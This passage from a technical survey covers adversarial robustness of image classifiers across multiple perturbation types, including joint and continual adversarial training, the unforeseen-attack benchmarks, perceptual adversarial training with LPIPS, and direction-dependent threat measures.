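Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can achieve an average risk below 1/2, the error rate of guessing. L∞ noise and rotation-translations nearly meet this definition here. L∞ and L1 noise meet it exactly in a version where the strong feature is always +1 or −1, because an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip that feature.

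The O(1/√N) term includes an unknown constant, so setting N = 49 does not give a usable bound. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier had less than 10% error against the noise and a different one had less than 10% against the spatial attack, but no single classifier could have an average error below about 42.5%. That figure applies only to the toy distribution, which was built without any features that survive both attacks. Photographs may contain such features.

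### Joint training on real images

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞ noise of up to 4/255, half the usual limit, with the rotations and shifts used by Engstrom and colleagues.

| Training | Union accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise only | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Both, "avg" strategy | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Both, "max" strategy | 65.7% | 72.4% |

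The L∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against L∞ noise alone, so its low accuracy of 8.7% on the union is almost entirely due to rotations and shifts. A network that matched the best specialist on each attack could reach at most 71.0% on the union, and "max" training came within 5.3 points of that. On MNIST, "max" training reached 83.8%, and the corresponding limit was 91.4%. Joint training evidently works much better on these images than the toy theorem might suggest, though it still loses some accuracy compared with the specialists.

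Some of that drop in accuracy may be avoidable. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy in training and fell short only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners. Sending images with black corners to the rotation-trained network and all others to the L∞-trained one would give the best possible average risk, but "Avg" training did not produce this rule or an equally good one.

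### Attackers who combine changes

Under a union, the attacker can rotate an image or add noise to it, but not both. Tramèr and Boneh therefore tested affine attacks, which use a fraction β of the spatial limits and a fraction 1 − β of the noise budget. With β = 1/2, for example, the attacker can rotate the image by 15°, shift it by 1.5 pixels and add noise of 2/255.

| Dataset | Combined changes | Accuracy on the union | Accuracy under the affine attack |
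|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two Lp attacks hardly helps because a network behaves almost like a linear function close to an image. Suppose full-strength L∞ noise lowers the correct label's score by a, and full-strength L1 noise lowers it by b. A mixture then lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. (Tramèr and Boneh construct a nonlinear classifier for which mixing does help, but their CIFAR-10 network lost only three points.)

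The damage from a spatial change need not be proportional to its size. If a one-pixel shift does most of the harm, the attacker can use a small part of the spatial budget and keep nearly all of the noise budget. In the toy problem, a swap with the nearest position uses 2 of the 49 positions and leaves 96% of the noise budget.

There is also little reason to make the attacker split one budget between noise and spatial changes, since faint noise is just as hard to see on a tilted picture as on an upright one. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) allowed the full rotation and shift followed by the full L∞ noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the union of the two attacks had 49.86% accuracy on that union and 14.25% under the combined attack. When they trained on a random choice of noise, a spatial change or both together,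 accuracy under the combined attack rose to 35.33%, and accuracy on the union barely fell. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends training on combinations to other visible changes and schedules the attack types in each combination.

### Choosing a norm at every step

Joint training can fail even when every perturbation set is an Lp ball. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with the "max" strategy. Its union accuracy, the share of inputs it classified correctly under all three attacks, was 52.4%, although models trained on only one of the attacks each had at least 71.8% accuracy against that attack.

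Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which the loss becomes flat and its gradient no longer guides an attack. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a network can resist L∞ noise of 0.3 by ignoring values below 0.3, since the noise can't raise a black pixel past that threshold. An L2 or L1 attacker can raise a few pixels past it, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD doesn't find these changes. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD and 14.0% under an attack that uses the network's decisions instead of its gradients. The jointly trained networks learned the same threshold.

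Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replace the separate attacks with a single one called multi steepest descent. At each step it computes one candidate change for each norm:

$$\delta_p=\mathcal P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad p\in\{1,2,\infty\}$$

Here δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the current change to the image, v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm p, and 𝒫_p projects the result back into that norm's ball. The L∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, while the L1 step concentrates on a few pixels. The attack keeps the candidate with the highest loss and repeats from there. This method can therefore switch norms between steps, whereas "max" training compares the norms only after each attack has finished.

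| Union of L∞, L2 and L1 | "Max" | "Avg" | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The new method was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% union accuracy in around 40% of the training configurations Maini and colleagues tried, while "max" exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Tramèr and Boneh's own "max" network had scored 52.4% on MNIST at the same three budgets, though they evaluated it with a different set of attacks.

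Multi steepest descent covers only Lp balls. It can switch between its three norms because the steps for each norm all update the same set of pixel changes. A rotation is instead defined by an angle, and Engstrom and colleagues found that following gradients does not reliably find the worst angle.

### Longer lists

Running 21 attacks on every image takes a great deal of compute. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from a network that is already robust to one Lp attack and fine-tune it with a single attack type at each step. They use three Lp attacks and 18 others, including Elastic, fog and JPEG compression.

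One method treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. An attack gets a higher score if the loss under it has been falling, or if losses under other attacks fell after the trainer used it. Rarely used attacks get a bonus so that their scores do not go out of date.

On CIFAR-10, this method reached 51.79% average robust accuracy, compared with 51.46% for "avg". Across Wang and colleagues' three datasets, it took an average of 2,408 seconds, compared with 47,241 for "avg". PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients before combining them, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 52.07% but was as slow as "avg".

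Nearly all of the time saving comes from running one attack per step. Choosing that attack at random took 2,387 seconds and reached 51.41%. The bandit scored 0.4 points higher, which is about the size of the variation between runs. It helped more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it beat random choice by 1.9 points. These scores are weighted averages, with half of the CIFAR-10 weight on the three Lp attacks, so accuracy would be lower against an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

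Wang and colleagues also measured how training on one attack affects robustness to others. They fine-tuned a network on 11 types of attack in turn, for three epochs (passes through the training data) each, and recorded the change in accuracy against all 11. Lp training improved robustness to most of the visible changes, but training on most visible changes reduced Lp robustness. Training on Gabor noise, a striped texture, improved robustness to many other types, while training on JPEG compression did the most harm. L∞ training improved robustness to L2 attacks, but L2 training reduced robustness to L∞ attacks. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, averaging about −0.3 percentage points. Some of these effects may depend on the order of training, because the network went through the types one after another.

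Xie and colleagues suggest why resisting colour changes conflicts with resisting Lp noise. A network resists colour changes only if its loss stays flat in the directions that alter colour. If the direction that separates two classes partly overlaps with those, the network needs a steeper slope in the remaining directions to keep the classes equally far apart, which makes it more vulnerable to Lp noise.

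On CIFAR-100, one existing joint method had 25.5% accuracy against L∞ noise and 2.9% against a colour attack, while another had 4.7% and 30.3%. Xie and colleagues' method reached 13.6% and 37.4%. It predicts the type of attack from the image's frequency spectrum and sends the image to filters trained for that type, much like the black-corner rule. Its accuracy is better balanced across the two attacks, but its L∞ accuracy is only about half that of the first method.

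### Adding attacks after deployment

A defender may not know every attack at the start. Dai and colleagues train a network on L2 attacks, then fine-tune it as other attacks become known, namely StAdv, L∞ and Recolor, which shifts colours. Plain fine-tuning on a new attack makes the network less robust to earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 network had 54.5% accuracy against StAdv after training on it, but only 11.17% after further training on L∞ alone.

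To reduce forgetting, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\max_{x'\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

where h(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, apart from a sampling error. With the penalty, accuracy against StAdv fell from 61.5% to 47.33% in the same experiment.

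Their full method also returns to earlier attacks during fine-tuning, using those with higher loss more often. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with training from scratch on all four attacks.

| Training | Hours | Union accuracy | Average accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 61.1 | 37.4% | 54.2% | 84.3% |
| Continual, with penalty | 26.9 | 34.9% | 58.9% | 87.6% |
| One random attack per batch | 13.2 | 30.8% | 54.3% | 86.3% |
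| "Avg" | 51.6 | 30.4% | 54.5% | 87.8% |

Continual training has the best average accuracy, but "max" training is still better against an attacker who can choose the kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

The main objection to all these methods is that a union still covers only a finite list of attacks. Adding an attack to the test can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged. A network that Dai and colleagues trained on L2 attacks with the penalty had 31.27% union accuracy on the four attacks above. A similar network, with a weaker penalty, had 5.94% on a list of twelve. Attackers can also use distortions that researchers haven't listed yet, as a pirate might by filming a television screen. Continual training lets the defender extend the list, but only after somebody has discovered the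 new attack, and the old network stays exposed until the fine-tuning is finished.

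## Measuring and training for attacks not known in advance

Researchers can estimate how a defence would cope with an attack not known in advance by testing it on distortions absent from its training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets up such a test by holding out attacks instead of images. The defender may train on L∞ noise, L2 noise or anything else except six reserved attacks, and the score depends only on those six.

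### Scoring a defence on reserved attacks

The reserved attacks are L1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. JPEG changes the frequency values that the file format stores, Fog and Snow imitate weather, and Gabor covers the image with striped noise. Each attack searches for its most damaging version.

Elastic is the spatial attack of the six. The attacker chooses a displacement W(i, j) for every pixel, with neither component larger than ε, and then smooths the whole field with a Gaussian blur G:

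$$V=G*W,\qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad x'(i,j)=x\big((i,j)+V(i,j)\big)$$

For an image 224 pixels across, the blur has a standard deviation of about 3 pixels. Blurring averages neighbouring displacements, so it cannot push any of them past ε. Elastic therefore has a hard limit on displacement, which StAdv lacks. If every entry of W is the same, the whole picture slides sideways, so a budget of ε = 1 allows the one-pixel shift of the white square. The test uses budgets from a quarter of a pixel to 16 pixels.

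An accuracy of 40% might be excellent against a violent attack and poor against a mild one. Kang and colleagues therefore divide by what a specialist can achieve. For an attack A at six strengths, the unforeseen attack robustness is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the accuracy of the network under test and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on A itself achieved at that strength. For Elastic, the six ATA values fall from 85.9% to 22.5% and add up to 402.3, so a network that averages 33.5% over the six strengths has a UAR of about 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over the six reserved attacks.

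Testing an attack at several strengths guards against a misleading choice of ε. One L2-trained network looked robust to small Elastic warps but failed against large ones.

The table shows results on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR(L∞) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
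| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, ε = 16, and L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ budget from 4 to 32 improved the network's result on the usual L∞ test but worsened its result on the reserved attacks, so someone who measured only L∞ robustness would choose the wrong network. The table also shows, however, that L2 training more than tripled the score of an undefended network. It helped against Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like L2 noise, but not against Fog. Adding L∞ attacks through "max" training doubled the computation and raised the score by 0.2 points.

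Even a UAR of 50.7 is far below the scores above 80 that models reach against an attack they were trained on directly. It is also hard to predict which other attacks a defence will work against. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) lists this among the field's open problems.

Some gains came without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image, raised the mUAR of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training on about a billion images raised a larger network's score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

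mUAR is generous to the defender, because it is an average and not a union accuracy, and because the attacks aim for one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error at all. Since L1 noise supplies a sixth of the score, mUAR is also not purely a measure of robustness outside Lp balls.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a heavily revised version under the same title. They dropped L1 and Fog from the main test and added Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. The main test now has eight attacks, none of them an ordinary Lp attack, and another eleven are available for tuning defences. They also expanded the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the normalised score with UA2, a simpler score that averages accuracy over the eight attacks at one medium strength.

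| Network | Clean accuracy | L∞ PGD, 4/255 | Elastic | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 27.7% |

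L2 training still beats L∞ training on the same architecture. The new finding is that a large modern network can do fairly well against warps without adversarial training or any L∞ robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every image wrong under faint L∞ noise but classifies 39.1% correctly under the Elastic attack, compared with 23.8% for an L∞-trained ConvNeXt. The two networks differ in size and training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of L∞ training.

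This weakens the argument that Lp robustness is a necessary first step. The argument still holds for an attacker who can use faint noise as well as warps, but not for one who can use only warps.

DINOv2's lead is somewhat uncertain because all eight attacks use PGD, which Kaufmann and colleagues found badly overstated this network's robustness to L∞ noise. Stronger attacks from AutoAttack cut its accuracy from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Stronger versions of the other attacks might lower DINOv2's UA2 too.

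The revision also compared the worst-case attacks with random versions of the same distortions. On the random versions, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and an L2-trained one 43.2%. When the distortions were optimised, the ordinary network scored 1.6% and the L2-trained one 13.9%. Testing on random snow and static would therefore favour the network that is easier to attack deliberately. In another comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after a thousand random tries per image and 7.2% after gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite for rotations and shifts, but those have only three parameters, far fewer than the attacks in the revision.

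People can still recognize most of the altered images. In a multiple-choice labelling study, the majority vote of four raters was correct on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. It was correct on only 80.2% of images altered by the Glitch attack, and raters called 16% of those images corrupted or ambiguous.

Training on several Lp balls helped more here than in the earlier study. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a method that trains against a union of Lp attacks and learns which noise to use scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. PixMix, which blends training images with other patterns, raised the score of one L∞-trained network from 37.3% to 45.1%.

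### Replacing pixel distance with perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to reduce vulnerability to unforeseen attacks, rather than only measure it, by choosing a perturbation set that would contain most of them. Their ideal set contains every change too small for people to see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that other researchers proposed in 2018.

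To compute LPIPS, feed both images through a trained image network and compare its internal activations:

1. At each layer l, the network produces a grid of w_l × h_l positions with a list of numbers at each. Rescale every list to length 1, and call the result ĝ_l(x).
2. Divide by √(w_l h_l), so that layers with many positions don't dominate.
3. Join all the layers into one long vector φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

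$$\phi(x)=\Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

The neural perceptual threat model allows every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the LPIPS distance. LPIPS compares a network's activations at matching positions. The network's later layers have coarse grids, so a shift of a pixel or two should change their activations only a little. But a 30° rotation moves content near the edges of a picture far from its original position, so it would probably count as a large change.

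To test LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two images were the same. The pairs covered seven attacks at three strengths each. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated strongly with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). The correlation for L2 distance was much weaker.

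That correlation compares averages over whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about single images. Even at the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed one of the two perceptual attacks in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%. They called identical images different only 4.1% of the time, so the second attack was often visible. It was also the stronger of the two, which suggests that a more effective search finds images on which LPIPS and human vision disagree.

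### The perceptual attack and perceptual training

This stronger attack is the Lagrangian perceptual attack. It is hard to pull an image back into an LPIPS ball, because the ball has an irregular shape that depends on a neural network. The attack therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty and searches for the x′ that maximises

$$\mathcal L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

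Here 𝓛 is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows steadily outside it. The attack runs for five rounds, starting with λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by ten whenever the result lands outside the ball. If the last result is still outside, a final step moves it back in.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the LPIPS ball in place of the Lp ball. Running five rounds of the attack on every training image would be too slow, so PAT uses a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10, and it skips the final step. The LPIPS network can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier itself. If it is the classifier, the distance changes during training.

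Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on L∞, L2, StAdv and a recolouring attack, plus JPEG on ImageNet-100. PAT trained on none of these.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | L∞ | StAdv | Union | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, own network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
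| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | "Max" over four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The L∞-trained networks fail almost completely on StAdv, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on StAdv had 0.1% accuracy against L∞ noise. PAT does much better across the listed attacks. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat "max" training, which trained on all four attacks, in a quarter of the training time.

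Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring how far each attack moves an image. Equally visible attacks lie at very different Lp distances but at similar LPIPS distances, so one LPIPS ball of moderate radius contains most of them.

### How much PAT achieves

PAT with AlexNet makes these gains on CIFAR-10 but loses 15 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of L∞ accuracy compared with L∞ training. The results also depend heavily on the size of the training ball. When Laidlaw and colleagues shrank it from 1.0 to 0.7, clean accuracy recovered to 80.0%, but StAdv accuracy fell from 64.5% to 33.2%.

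PAT even beat a network trained on StAdv itself, which had 53.9% accuracy, but that network had trained on smaller warps than it could have. When the limit on warp size in training was doubled, its accuracy rose to 76.1%, though it still had almost no robustness to L∞ and L2 noise.

A more serious problem is that the best ImageNet-100 network keeps 2.4% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack, as the last column of the table shows. PAT makes the network robust to five attacks that lie in or near the perceptual ball but search it less thoroughly than the Lagrangian attack does. It does not come close to making the network robust throughout the ball, and a better attack that nobody has written yet could lower accuracy as much as the Lagrangian attack does.

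Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on their own eight attacks, using the same 100 classes. PAT's advantage over L2 training nearly disappeared, with PAT scoring 26.2% and the best L2-trained network 25.0%. The best L∞-trained network scored 17.5%. Adding a penalty on changes in the network's high-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. These scores are averages over more visible attacks, so they don't contradict the union results of Laidlaw and colleagues.

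The main results also don't include large rigid movements. StAdv makes small local warps, and a network that withstands them may still fail on a 30° rotation. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately leave out visible changes, such as stickers placed on an object. They therefore address the indistinguishable row of Gilmer and colleagues' table. The pirate has no more reason to stay inside an LPIPS ball than inside an L∞ ball.

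### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. PAT never trains on an image that looks the same to people but has a large LPIPS distance from the original, because the image falls outside the ball. PAT may also train the classifier to give the wrong label to an image that looks different but has a small distance.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily small pixel changes mislead perceptual metrics. In the test, a metric is given a reference image and two candidates, and must pick the candidate that people would find more similar to the reference. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker adds L∞ noise of up to 4/255 to the reference image.

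| Network behind the metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

CLIP and DINO are general-purpose image networks. To make one robust, Croce and colleagues trained it to give a noisy image nearly the same internal representation that the original network gave the clean image. This also brought the similarity metric built on the network closer to human judgement on clean images, whereas two earlier robust metrics, R-LPIPS and LipSim, had lost accuracy on them. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim uses a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, which provably limits how much L2 noise can change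 that output.

A perceptual metric need not be as fragile as LPIPS, but the robust metrics are still vulnerable. On BAPPS, they fall well below chance under attack. BAPPS is closer than NIGHTS to what PAT needs a metric to judge, because it contains small patches of photographs with various corruptions, while NIGHTS contains pictures that differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects.

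The repair also reintroduces the Lp ball. Croce and colleagues trained their metrics on L∞ noise and tested them on L∞ and L2 noise, so a spatial warp might still fool them. They used the metrics to find similar images and filter out unsafe ones, not to set the limits for adversarial training.

### A distance that depends on direction

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses no neural networks. It starts with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes to it, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave a picture of a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into something else. Because all four changes are the same size, an L∞ ball around the photograph must include all of them or none.

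Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far a change moves the image towards examples of other classes. Take a set of training images x̃ with labels different from that of x. For a change δ, the threat is

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max\big(\langle\delta,\ \tilde x-x\rangle,\,0\big)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2}$$

The inner product ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the two lists of pixel changes entry by entry and adds the products. Muthukumar and colleagues set β = 1/2, so moving halfway towards an image of another class gives a threat of at least 1. On ImageNet they use 50 images from each class.

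In the white square example, suppose that the only other class is a completely white image, which differs from the original in 768 background pixels. Moving the square one pixel to the right brightens 16 of those pixels, so the threat is 16/(½ × 768) ≈ 0.04. Fading the background halfway to white has a threat of 1. Under L∞, the shift is the larger change, at 1 compared with 0.5 for the fade.

If the exact class boundaries were known, a perfect classifier would be robust to every change with a threat below 1. This would remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy that arises with a large Lp ball. The allowed set is also convex (it has no dents or holes), so standard attacks can easily move an image back into it.

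With real data, the boundaries are unknown, and the training images only sample them. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 kinds of corruption at five severities. A single threshold included most of these corruptions while excluding the differences between images of different classes, which was not possible with L∞ distance. The measure performed about as well as DreamSim, a perceptual metric that needs large pretrained networks and human similarity judgements. Severe weather effects scored as high threats under both measures.

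An image with a low threat score may still be unrecognizable. Random noise points toward almost no training image in particular, so even noise strong enough to hide the object may score low. The list of harmless corruptions includes an elastic warp but no rotations or shifts. The comparison also uses the average threat for each corruption, whereas an attacker would look for the worst case.
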